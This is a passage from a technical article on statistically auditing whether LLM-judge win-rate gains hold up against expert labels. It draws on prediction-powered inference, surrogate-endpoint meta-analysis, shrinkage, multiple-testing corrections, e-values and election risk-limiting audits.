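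Another approach estimates how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the new answer among those where the experts do. *Specificity* is the share on which it prefers the baseline among those where the experts do. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate prevalence with imperfect measurements then converts the judge's win rate into a true one:

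true win rate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge's win rate is 60 per cent, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, the true win rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. But if specificity in this cell has fallen to 0.6, the true rate is 0.2/0.4, or 50 per cent, and the whole gain is spurious. A team that borrowed the error rates from another cell would miss this.

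The division also magnifies chance errors when the judge is weak. Landesberg and Narayan compared the formula with their own calibration method on 9,999 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where the denominator averaged about 0.41. Both methods gave valid intervals, but the formula's extended 13.6 points on either side of the estimate, while calibration's extended 1.5.

The formula did better when the calibration and test data had different win rates, and its bias stayed below 0.7 points. When the true win rate was 30 per cent in the calibration data and 51 per cent in the test data, the paper's own method underestimated the rate by 14 points. With a calibration rate of 70 per cent, it overestimated by the same amount. A calibration function learned where the new model usually wins will be biased towards predicting that it wins elsewhere too. A cell can therefore fail the residual test because its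 true win rate differs from the calibration cell's, even if the judge is as good as before at telling better answers from worse ones. The calibrated figure is wrong in either case, but only a drop in sensitivity or specificity shows that the judge itself has become less accurate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the evaluated model's failure rate together, from labels on that model's own outputs. With few labels, such estimates can be implausible, so the method keeps each error rate inside a 75 per cent credible interval computed from the labels. This introduces a little bias when the true rate lies outside the interval, but it reduces the variance. The squared error was up to about 9 per cent lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30 per cent lower when the outputs were grouped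 by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

That makes the method attractive for cells with 50 labels or fewer. But an estimate with some bias is less useful when the audit is meant to rule out a small gap.

### Limits on the saving

Better statistical methods cannot make up for a weak judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that with yes-or-no verdicts and uniform sampling, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI with the best λ. It also shows that if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at the task, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the proxy can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many outputs the judge scores.

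A judge that usually agrees with the experts may still save no labels. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is also right about 900 of the answers. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Half its flags are then false, ρ² is 0.44, and the team saves 44 per cent of the labels. At worst, the judge approves every answer. It still agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time, but the saving is zero because its scores provide no information about which answers are wrong.

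On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the greatest possible saving in labels was below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert preferences as the reference, it came close to half for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts consistently increased the saving, which slightly exceeded half when Llama-3.1-405B judged the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B.

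The limit has exceptions. Checking an answer may be much easier than producing it, and a judge that makes half as many errors as the model could in principle save up to three-quarters of the labels. The proof also does not cover non-uniform sampling, as in active inference. When two models have a win rate near 50 per cent, almost any useful judge agrees with the experts more often than the new model wins, so the theorem's condition does not hold. The correlation formula still applies in that case, and under it halving the labels requires 85 per cent agreement.

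Disagreement among the human judges sets a separate limit. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tested a method equivalent to PPI on summaries and answers to questions, with about 10,000 human judgements. It reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7 to 13 per cent. They show that the number of labels falls by the factor

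(1 − ρ² + γ) / (1 + γ)

where ρ is now the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many people, and γ is the variance between people judging one output divided by the variance between outputs. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric would have saved only half the labels.

That study's metrics were word-overlap measures and a simple comparison of sentence meanings, and current LLM judges are much better. The second limit remains because it concerns people, though clearer tasks can raise it. When workers edited each summary until it was good and the researchers counted the changes, γ fell to 0.36. The editing task took longer, cost $0.40 a summary instead of $0.15, and measured something slightly different from overall quality.

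### Where the proxy has failed

Chaganty and colleagues also found that a metric's correlation with human judgments varied considerably from one system to another. This variation is a problem in an audit because training against a judge can make the scores bunch near the top, where the remaining differences are only weakly related to quality. The correlation then falls, and the saving in labels falls with the square of the correlation.

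The cell with 200 confident pairs illustrates this. If the judge were right about them, its probabilities would correlate at about 0.4 with the experts' verdicts and would save 16 per cent of the labels. Since the experts have no preference, the correlation is zero and no labels are saved. The exception is a judge that overrates all the new model's answers by the same amount. This inflates the gain, but the scores still predict which answers are better than others, so they still save labels.

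Suppose a team finds a correlation of 0.6 in its validation data and cuts the sample in every cell from 263 labels to 168. A test for a 60 per cent win rate keeps its 90 per cent power in cells where that correlation holds, but power falls to about 75 per cent where the correlation has dropped to 0.2. The team should therefore budget labels as if the proxy were useless and still apply the correction, since any help from the proxy will narrow the interval. It should also record the correlation in each cell. With 263 labels, the correlation's standard error is about 0.06 or less, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 would be unmistakable and would be a reason to distrust the judge in that cell even if the mean residual were zero.

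## What audited configurations say about unaudited ones

The methods so far need expert labels from each cell they assess. If the invented team audits 15 of its 240 cells, it has only proxy gains for the other 225. It can estimate how true gains varied with proxy gains in the audited cells and assume that the same relation holds in the rest. Predictions made this way can look as precise as a direct audit, but most of that precision comes from the assumption.

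### Predicting a true gain from a proxy gain

Medical researchers face a similar problem. A cancer trial can take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers look for a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier measurement such as tumour shrinkage. To check a surrogate, they gather past trials that recorded both outcomes and treat each trial as a single data point. The surrogate has good *trial-level surrogacy* if treatments with larger effects on it also had larger effects on survival. Each audited cell corresponds to a trial, its proxy gain to the effect on the surrogate, and its true gain to the effect on survival.

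Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, describe the standard model, which fits a straight line through the trials. In audit terms:

true gain = λ₀ + λ₁ × proxy gain + e

The error e, with standard deviation ψ, represents real differences between cells that the proxy gain does not explain. An ideal surrogate has λ₀ equal to zero, so that no effect on the surrogate implies no effect on the outcome, a nonzero slope λ₁, and ψ equal to zero, so that the prediction is perfect.

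Fitting a line requires proxy gains of different sizes, and in the 240-cell example they are all equal. Suppose instead that a second team audits 20 randomly chosen cells with 263 comparisons each. The proxy has scored so many outputs that chance barely affects its gains, which average 10 points with a standard deviation of about 5. The fitted line is:

true gain = −2 + 0.6 × proxy gain

The expert estimates scatter around this line with a standard deviation s of 3.7 points. Part of that scatter is chance, because each estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points. Variances add, so the true gains scatter around the line with a standard deviation ψ = √(3.7² − 3.1²), or about 2 points.

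For an unaudited cell with a proxy gain of x, the variance of the prediction is

ψ² + s² × [1/20 + (x − 10)²/500]

where 500 is the sum of the squared distances of the 20 proxy gains from their mean. The part in brackets reflects uncertainty about the line, which grows as x moves away from the gains the team audited. A 95 per cent prediction interval extends about 2.1 standard deviations on either side.

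| Proxy gain in the new cell | Predicted true gain | 95% prediction interval | Chance that the true gain is below 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −3.9 to 5.9 | 80% |
| 10 | 4 | −0.6 to 8.6 | 33% |
| 15 | 7 | 2.1 to 11.9 | 5% |
| 20 | 10 | 4.2 to 15.8 | 1% |

The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a true effect above zero. Researchers find it by solving for the point where the prediction limit equals zero, as Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) explain in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*. Here the lower limit reaches zero at a proxy gain of 11 points. If the team counts any true gain below 3 points as spurious, the lower limit has to reach 3, which takes a proxy gain of 17. A team can also start from the risk it will accept. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* derives, for each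 subgroup of patients, the smallest surrogate effect that keeps the chance of a harmful true effect below a chosen level. An audit team could calculate such a threshold for each language.

At a proxy gain of 10, the prediction is as precise as about 500 expert comparisons in the new cell would be. But 20 cells give only a rough estimate of ψ. The data are compatible with any value from zero to about 4.5 points, and a ψ of 4.5 would raise the threshold effect from 11 points to about 23. To narrow that range, the team would have to audit more cells. Scoring more outputs with the proxy would not help, since the proxy gain is already precise.

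Medical researchers often summarise a surrogate by its trial-level R², the share of the variation in true effects that the surrogate's effects explain. Sofeu and Rondeau note that it is unclear how high R² has to be, which is one reason for calculating a threshold effect. R² is also very unstable with few trials. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used four trials with 1,332 patients to examine whether traces of cancer left after treatment predict how long patients with follicular lymphoma go without the disease worsening. In one analysis, R² was 0 with all four trials and 0.98 without a trial in which patients on the experimental treatment had done worse than patients on the standard one. Both confidence intervals ran from 0 to 1. An audit team could similarly make a useless proxy look excellent by discarding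 its worst cell as an outlier.

Prediction intervals also assume that errors are roughly bell-shaped, an assumption that fits rare, large failures poorly. In the 240-cell example, the true gains average 9 points with a standard deviation of 3. A normal 95 per cent interval for an unaudited cell would run from about 3 to 15 points, even though one cell in ten has no gain. In such cases, the share of audited cells that failed is a better guide than the interval.

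### Noise in the measured gains

Chance in the expert estimates also weakens the correlation between proxy gains and true gains. The *reliability* of a set of measured gains is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. If the proxy's and the experts' sampling errors are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy gains × reliability of expert gains)

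When true gains vary by 3 points, as in the 240-cell example, the expert gains have a reliability of about 0.5 with 263 comparisons per cell and about 0.06 with 17. With 17 comparisons, even a proxy that matched every true gain exactly would show a correlation of only 0.24 with the expert gains, so a team could easily reject a good proxy.

Online companies have studied this problem in their archives of A/B tests, which show random groups of users different versions of a product. The outcome that a company cares about, its *north star*, is often too slow or noisy to decide a short test, so it looks for a quicker proxy that moved with the north star in past tests. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, worked with 307 such tests. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the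 north star:

quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose a strong judge's true gains correlate at 0.9 with the experts', but the team can run it on so few prompts that noise equals the real variation. Its quality is then 0.64, while a weaker metric with a correlation of 0.7 and a noise ratio of 0.1 scores 0.67. With ten times as many prompts, the strong judge would reach 0.86 and be the better choice. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off among 70 metrics in over 300 experiments. The metrics that detected effects most often tended to correlate least with the long-term north star metric.

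Noise can also inflate a correlation. If the experts and the proxy judge the same prompts, a sample that happens to suit the new model raises both gains. The covariance across cells is then the covariance of the true gains plus the covariance of the sampling errors. The usual remedy is to estimate the error covariance and subtract it. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2026) does this for medical trials, and Tripuraneni and colleagues use a hierarchical model for the same purpose.

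*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) shows that subtraction can make it harder to choose the best proxy. The archive held 262 experiments on a consumer platform and 69 candidate proxies. The north star metric was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. Its reliability was 0.104, so only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects was real. A few experiments also dominated the fits, and for the typical candidate the archive provided only as much information as about ten equally informative experiments.

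Provenzano measured agreement without shared errors by splitting each experiment's customers into two random halves and comparing the proxy's effect in one half with the north star's effect in the other. Candidate proxies with more shared error tended to agree more with the north star on this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.65, so the shared error helped to identify good proxies.

A small example from the paper shows why subtracting the shared error can make rankings less reliable. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and a shared error of 1.0, and proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Exact subtraction leaves 1.0 and 0.8, a gap of 0.2, but the noise from having few experiments is as large as before. Ranking the two proxies as reliably as without the correction would therefore take sixteen times as many experiments. In simulations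 based on the archive, the uncorrected correlation ordered 81.7 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 64.3 per cent for the most aggressive correction. A mild correction that adjusted only for noise in the proxy did best, at 85.4 per cent. When the simulation had no shared error, the uncorrected figure fell to 60.2 per cent, and most of the corrections did better.

These results are about ranking proxies. To predict the size of a true gain, a team still needs to remove the noise. The ranking result also depends on the archive, because shared error reflects how closely the proxy and the true metric agree on individual customers or, in an audit, on individual prompts. That agreement alone does not validate a gain. An audit team can easily avoid the shared error. If experts judge 263 of a cell's 1,000 prompts, the team can use the other 737 to calculate the proxy gain for the regression.

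### Partial pooling

A team may have a few expert labels in a cell, too few for a verdict. It can rely on those labels alone, or ignore them and use the average of similar cells. A hierarchical model takes a position between the two, known as *partial pooling* or *shrinkage*. It assumes that the true gains in a group of similar cells vary around a common mean with variance τ², and that a cell's own estimate has sampling variance σ². *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the resulting estimate:

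pooled estimate = group mean + w × (cell estimate − group mean), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Suppose experts make 50 comparisons in a cell and prefer the new model in 46 per cent, a gain of −4 points with a standard error of 7. Similar cells have an average gain of 6 points and a standard deviation of 4. Then w is 16/(16 + 50), or 0.24, and the pooled estimate is 6 − 0.24 × 10 = 3.6 points. Its standard deviation is the square root of wσ², about 3.5 points, which is half that of the direct estimate. With 263 comparisons and the same result, w would be 0.63 and the pooled estimate −0.3 points. An unaudited cell has no direct estimate, so its w is zero and its predicted gain is the group mean.

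The team can replace the group mean with a prediction from a regression. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues did this in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) to estimate language models' accuracy on narrow topics with few questions. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the mean squared error was on average 30 per cent lower than with each topic's own data alone and 20 per cent lower than with the regression alone. The gain was small or absent where topics had plenty of questions.

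Each cell belongs to several groups at once, because it shares its configuration with some cells, its task with others and its language with others again. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how models' performance differs between languages, handles this with a hierarchical model that has separate terms for languages and for their combinations with models and benchmarks. For an audit, a simple version is:

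proxy gap = average + configuration effect + task effect + language effect + remainder

Suppose the language effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and the remainder has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the team has learned the other effects from its audits, the error in its prediction of the gap in an unaudited cell has a standard deviation of 2 points when it knows the language effect, and 3.6 points when it has audited nothing in that language.

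Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, combine shrinkage with prediction-powered inference. They first compute the PPI estimate in each cell with the best weight λ, then pull it towards the proxy's own average there:

estimate = w × PPI estimate + (1 − w) × proxy average, where w = ω/(ω + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the cell's PPI estimate. The method uses the same ω for every cell and chooses it to minimise an estimate of the total squared error. If the proxy's averages are usually close to the truth, ω is small and the pull is strong. Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on Amazon reviews, with labels for 20 per cent of the data and two versions of a predictor.

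| Method | Squared error with the basic predictor (thousandths) | Squared error with the tuned predictor (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Predictor's average only | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PPI with the best λ | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Adaptive shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Adaptive shrinkage had the lowest error with each predictor, but it beat the labels alone in only 71 per cent of the individual problems with one predictor and 81 per cent with the other. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) similarly reports that shrinkage made estimates more accurate for around 90 per cent of treatment groups, but not for the rest.

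In an audit, the estimates that shrinkage makes worse are likely to be those of the spurious gains. Suppose each of the 240 cells had 263 comparisons and the proxy's scores did not predict individual verdicts. The best ω would equal the average squared proxy gap, about 10, and w would be about 0.51. Shrinkage would halve the average squared error across all cells but nearly triple it in the 24 bad cells, where the estimated gain would average about 5 points although the true gain is zero. Pooled estimates are therefore useful for describing the whole set of cells, but a team should not rely on a pooled estimate to clear a suspicious cell.

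In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) derives a similar compromise for deciding which product changes to launch at Netflix. The weight on the north star rises with the size of the experiment, and the weight on the proxy rises with its quality. Chou concludes that the better a company's proxy, the more experiments it should run and the smaller each should be. This suggests auditing fewer cells in more depth when the proxy is doubtful, although Chou aims to maximise the total benefit from launches rather than to find failures.

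### When unaudited cells are different

Regression and pooling both assume *exchangeability*, meaning that the team has no reason to expect unaudited cells to differ from audited ones in ways the model doesn't include. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all their experiments come from one population, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Stijven and Gilbert discuss exchangeability for COVID-19 vaccine trials from 2020 and 2021. A surrogate that worked in those trials may justify its use in similar ones, but not in trials of vaccines with a different mechanism or against different variants.

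The assumption fails if the team chose its audits by risk and then ignored that choice in the analysis. Suppose, as before, that 12 of 40 high-risk cells and 12 of 200 low-risk cells have spurious gains. The average true gain is 7 points in the high-risk group and 9.4 in the low-risk group. A team that audits only high-risk cells would predict 7 points everywhere and expect 60 spurious gains among the low-risk cells instead of 12. If developers had picked the cells they were proudest of, the team would overestimate true gains and expect too few spurious ones. Selecting by proxy gain does less harm, because the regression already includes proxy gain.

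The team can detect this failure only if it picked some cells at random, by comparing them with the cells it picked for their risk. If the risky cells lie mostly below the fitted line and the random ones mostly above it, the team should add the risk score to the regression or weight each cell by the inverse of its inclusion probability.

A new base model or reward can change the relation between proxy gains and the gains experts find in audits. Papanikos and colleagues report that in an early analysis of chemotherapy trials for advanced colorectal cancer, effects on the time before the disease worsened strongly predicted effects on survival. The relationship was weaker in a later analysis that included newer targeted drugs. Researchers still borrow results across populations when they have nothing better. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*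 cites a heart failure trial whose threshold for improvement in walking distance came from patients with high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

A team can test for such a change before it matters by leaving out all the audited cells with one reward, fitting the line to the rest and predicting the cells it left out. Leaving out one cell at a time, as researchers commonly do with medical trials, is too easy a test because other cells with the same reward remain in the data. The team should also audit a few cells with any new reward. The prediction interval for each of these cells must allow for sampling error in the new expert audit, which widens it from about ±4.6 points to ±8 at a proxy gain of 10 points. If the old line still held, two or more of five new results would fall outside their intervals only about 2 per cent of the time. Several misses on the same side strongly suggest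 that the line no longer applies, as do proxy gains larger than any in the audited cells.

Papanikos and colleagues partly address this problem with a model that can treat the slope for each class of treatment as either similar to the others or unrelated to them, and the data determine how much weight each possibility gets. This keeps the slope for an unusual class from being shrunk too far toward the others, but only if the class has enough trials to show that it is unusual.

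Pooling across languages can also hide a problem in one of them. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that average scores differed significantly between languages for every LLM judge and reward model it tested. Whether a language scored above or below average could depend on the task. Four reward models scored Greek answers 1.23 standard deviations above the average language on chat but 0.69 below it on safety, so an overall figure for Greek hides two opposite errors. However, these are differences in scores and may not appear in the gains.

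Suppose every gain in Telugu is spurious and every gain in the other seven languages is a real 10 points. The overall average is 8.75 points, which looks healthy. With two audited Telugu cells of 50 comparisons each, a hierarchical model would typically estimate the Telugu gain at about 6 points. With 263 comparisons per cell, the estimate would be 2.6 points, still above the true value of zero.

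The warning signs are a large difference between a language's raw average and its pooled estimate, or residuals from one language that all lie on the same side of the line. The team should report both the raw average and the pooled estimate, with the number of comparisons behind them. With 263 comparisons per cell, the raw Telugu average would be about four standard errors below the overall average, which is easy to notice. With 50, it would be less than two standard errors below and could be mistaken for chance. If the team audited no Telugu cells, neither sign can appear, and the model will predict a gain of 10 points for Telugu.

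## Auditing in rounds without too many false alarms

A team that spends its whole expert budget at once can't follow up on what it finds. If it holds some labels back, it can check a language that the first sample missed, add comparisons to undecided cells and stop early where the answer is already clear. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, point out that a team must set a fixed budget before it knows how many labels the decision needs, so it may waste labels or run out too soon.

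The error rate of a standard test applies to one hypothesis, tested once, on data that wasn't used to choose it. Auditing in rounds usually violates all three conditions.

### Testing many cells

Suppose the invented team tested all 240 cells and flagged any where the experts' win rate was significantly below the proxy's 60 per cent. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly flag about 11 of the 216 cells with real gains. Even if the team also caught 22 of the 24 spurious gains, a third of its flags would be wrong. Even a smaller audit that included only 15 cells with real gains would have a 54 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

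The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, for each cell. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances for each cell, so it is at most 5 per cent.

A less strict approach limits the *false discovery rate*. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values*, define this as the expected proportion of discoveries that are false. In an audit, a discovery is a flagged cell. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses each cell's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. To keep the rate at or below α with m tests:

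1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with a limit of αi/m.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that cell and every cell with a smaller p-value.

Here is an example with ten cells and α = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
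| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No |

The procedure flags the first four cells, including the third, even though it does not meet its own limit. Without a correction the team would flag six cells, and with a Bonferroni correction it would flag only one.

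For all 240 cells, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Cut-off for the p-value | Sound cells flagged | Comparisons per cell for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 10.8 | 214 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | About 0.01 | 2.2 | 325 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 580 |

All of these designs need more audits than the team has, but the corrections matter for small audits too. With 15 cells and 267 comparisons in each, the Bonferroni correction lowers the power to catch a spurious gain from about 95 to 71 per cent.

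Benjamini–Hochberg suits triage, where a flag only leads to more comparisons and one wrong flag in ten does little harm. In a shipping decision, the serious error is to release a spurious gain, so the null hypothesis should be that the gain is spurious. A team that ships every cell where it rejects that null should use Bonferroni, because controlling the false discovery rate limits only the average share of shipped gains that are spurious. A 5 per cent rate would allow one shipped gain in twenty to be spurious, possibly the one in the medical assistant.

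No correction for multiple testing is needed when a decision requires every test to succeed. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) explains this for elections with several winners. Auditors test whether each reported winner beat each reported loser, and confirm the result only if all the tests succeed. If a reported winner really lost to a reported loser, the auditors can wrongly confirm the result only if the test of that pair is wrong, which has at most a 5 per cent chance. Similarly, a team that ships a configuration only after showing a gain in all eight languages can test each language at the 5 per cent level. The drawback is low power. If the tests are independent and each has 90 per cent power, a configuration that is better in all eight languages would pass every test only 43 per cent of the time.

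### Looking repeatedly

Suppose experts judge a sound cell in batches of 50, and the team runs a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level after each batch, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent after one batch, about 8 per cent after two, 14 per cent after five and 19 per cent after ten, and it approaches 100 per cent if testing continues indefinitely. An unlucky run of early verdicts would normally average out as more came in, but stopping at the first significant result prevents this.

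In *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*, Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018) give the same warning about election audits that enlarge their samples in steps. The true error rate can be much higher than the stated one unless auditors use tests designed for repeated looks at the data or correct for the number of steps.

A team that plans exactly five looks can keep its overall false-alarm rate within 5 per cent by testing at the 1 per cent level each time. This is slightly stricter than necessary because successive looks share data, and testing at about 1.6 per cent each time would give 5 per cent overall. Neither level allows for a sixth look, which a team may be tempted to add when the fifth is almost significant.

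### Betting against a hypothesis

An *e-value* provides a guarantee without requiring a fixed schedule. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the new model wins at most half of its comparisons. A bettor starts with £1 and, before each comparison, stakes 20 per cent of the total on the new model at even odds. Each win multiplies the total by 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.8.

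If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor's average total never rises above £1, whatever rule decides when to stop. The chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. The team can therefore check the total after every comparison and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the total reaches £20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

After 60 wins in 100 comparisons, the bettor has about £7.50, which is not enough for the team to stop. After 90 wins in 150, the bettor has £20.50 and the team can stop. A conventional one-sided test would have rejected the null hypothesis at 60 wins in 100, but only if the team had planned to look just once.

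At a true win rate of 60 per cent, the bettor needs about 150 comparisons on average. If the team gives up after 263, it uses only about 136 on average but detects the gain about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a single test on 263 comparisons.

The right stake depends on the true win rate. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a bet can use the ratio of a result's probability under the expected alternative to its probability under the null hypothesis. With an expected win rate of 60 per cent and a null of 50 per cent, the ratios are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for a win and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for a loss, which correspond to a 20 per cent stake. If the true rate is 55 per cent, that stake makes almost no progress, while a 10 per cent stake would succeed after about 600 comparisons on average. A team that doesn't know the true rate can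 divide the initial £1 among several stakes and add up the results.

A *confidence sequence* extends the idea to intervals. It uses an imaginary bettor against each possible win rate, and at any moment the interval contains the rates whose bettors have not yet reached £20. With at least 95 per cent probability, the true rate stays inside the interval from the first comparison to the last, so the team can call a gain real, spurious or undecided at any time. This guarantee requires a wider interval. At 263 comparisons, a confidence sequence extends about 9 points either side of the estimate, compared with about 6 for an ordinary 95 per cent interval.

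Proxy scores can reduce the number of labels a sequential test needs. SOLD, a method from Zhou and colleagues, draws one prompt at a time and bets on a judge-based estimate that the new label corrects, as in prediction-powered inference. It stops when it can classify an update as improved, worsened or unchanged within a tolerance. SOLD also chooses which prompts to label, and Zhou and colleagues show that Neyman allocation can be a very poor way to choose them. A surprising label on a prompt where the judge was confident would have a huge weight, so every stake must be tiny enough for the bettor to survive such a label, even if none ever appears.

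In simulations, Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average, while uniform sampling needed only 1.16 times as many with the judge's correction and 2.45 times as many without the judge. In one hard case, the number of labels Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy improved from 93.3 to 99.9 per cent. On real model updates tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as SOLD, and uniform sampling needed 1.36 times as many with the judge's correction and 5.4 times as many without the judge.

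Uniform sampling with a correction is therefore a reasonable default for an audit in rounds, and is much simpler than an optimised design. The experiments treated every label as correct and did not use the judge as the training reward. When the researchers made the judge confidently wrong on 5 per cent of the prompts where one version was better, in one setting a rival design needed 12 per cent fewer labels than SOLD.

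### Election audits

Risk-limiting election audits, which Hall and colleagues piloted in California, now generally use sequential tests of this kind. The null hypothesis is that the reported outcome is wrong. Auditors draw paper ballots at random until they can reject that hypothesis or have counted every ballot by hand. The *risk limit*, for example 5 per cent, is the highest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong outcome. By 2018, according to Ottoboni and colleagues, Colorado and Rhode Island required these audits by law.

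Waudby-Smith and colleagues score each ballot 1 if it is for the reported winner, Alice, 0 if it is for Bob, and ½ if it contains no valid vote. Alice won if the average over all ballots is above ½. The same calculation gives a new model's win rate when a tie counts as half a win. Because auditors draw ballots without replacement, the fair odds change slightly as they go. If the early ballots favour Alice and the null hypothesis is true, the remaining ballots must favour Bob.

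The number of ballots officials need to sample depends mainly on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. If Alice has 60 per cent of the vote, about 150 ballots are enough on average. If she has 54 per cent, the average is about 950. Officials can stop sampling at any point and count every ballot, because this cannot increase the chance of confirming a wrong result.

Ottoboni and colleagues extend the method to strata that need different kinds of audit. In some Colorado counties, auditors could check how the voting system had read each ballot, while in others they could only look at the ballots. An error large enough to change the outcome might lie mostly in one group of counties or be split between the two. The method computes a combined p-value for every possible split, and the audit stops only if the largest of these p-values is below the risk limit. An evaluation team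 could test an average gain across languages the same way if some languages needed a different judging procedure.

### The same burden of proof for proxy gains

A team could likewise presume that a proxy gain is spurious until expert judgements show otherwise. A handful of comparisons would then leave the gain unproven. If the team instead presumed that gains were real, so few comparisons would rarely lead it to reject one, and a developer would benefit from auditing as little as possible.

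In the invented example, suppose the team audits randomly chosen cells with the betting test and gives up on a cell after 263 comparisons. With 4,000 comparisons, it would audit about 27 cells and confirm about 21 real gains, compared with 13 if it ran a single test on 267 comparisons in each of 15 cells. On average, it would mistakenly confirm no more than about 0.14 spurious gains.

About 195 real gains would still be unproven, so a team can't apply this standard to every cell on that budget. It makes most sense for gains that a release or a public claim depends on. A higher threshold also requires more comparisons. Proving that a true 60 per cent win rate is above 53 per cent takes about 310 on average, twice as many as proving that it is above 50 per cent.

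Audits of proxy gains differ from election audits when the evidence is inconclusive. A full hand count settles an election if the paper ballots are trustworthy, which Ottoboni and colleagues say needs its own check. Having experts judge all 1,000 pairs in a cell is expensive, and it doesn't settle whether the gain is real if the experts share a taste for long answers. It is more practical to keep the baseline model in that cell or report the gain as unproven.

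### Moving labels to unsettled cells

Choosing which cell to label next is a *bandit* problem, named after the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines. Lee's two-stage screening and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's tests of a booking agent both use early results to decide where to direct further effort. In an audit, cells whose intervals lie wholly above or below the threshold need no more labels. The team should use the remaining labels on cells whose intervals contain the threshold, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm.

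A cell whose true win rate is almost exactly at the threshold could use up the whole audit budget, so the team also needs to limit the number of audits per cell. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) explains why such a limit often does little harm. It considers a policymaker who can treat K of M groups, such as schools, and wants to choose those that would benefit most. Rough estimates are enough to classify groups far from the cut-off. Groups very near it would benefit by similar amounts, so confusing them reduces the total benefit only slightly.

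To come within a fraction ε of the best total benefit, the policymaker therefore needs to estimate each group's benefit only to within about √ε. This takes on the order of M/ε samples instead of M/ε². With M = 60 groups and ε = 0.1, that is 600 samples instead of 6,000, ignoring constant factors. In data from five randomised trials, the method found nearly optimal choices with even fewer samples than the theory predicted.

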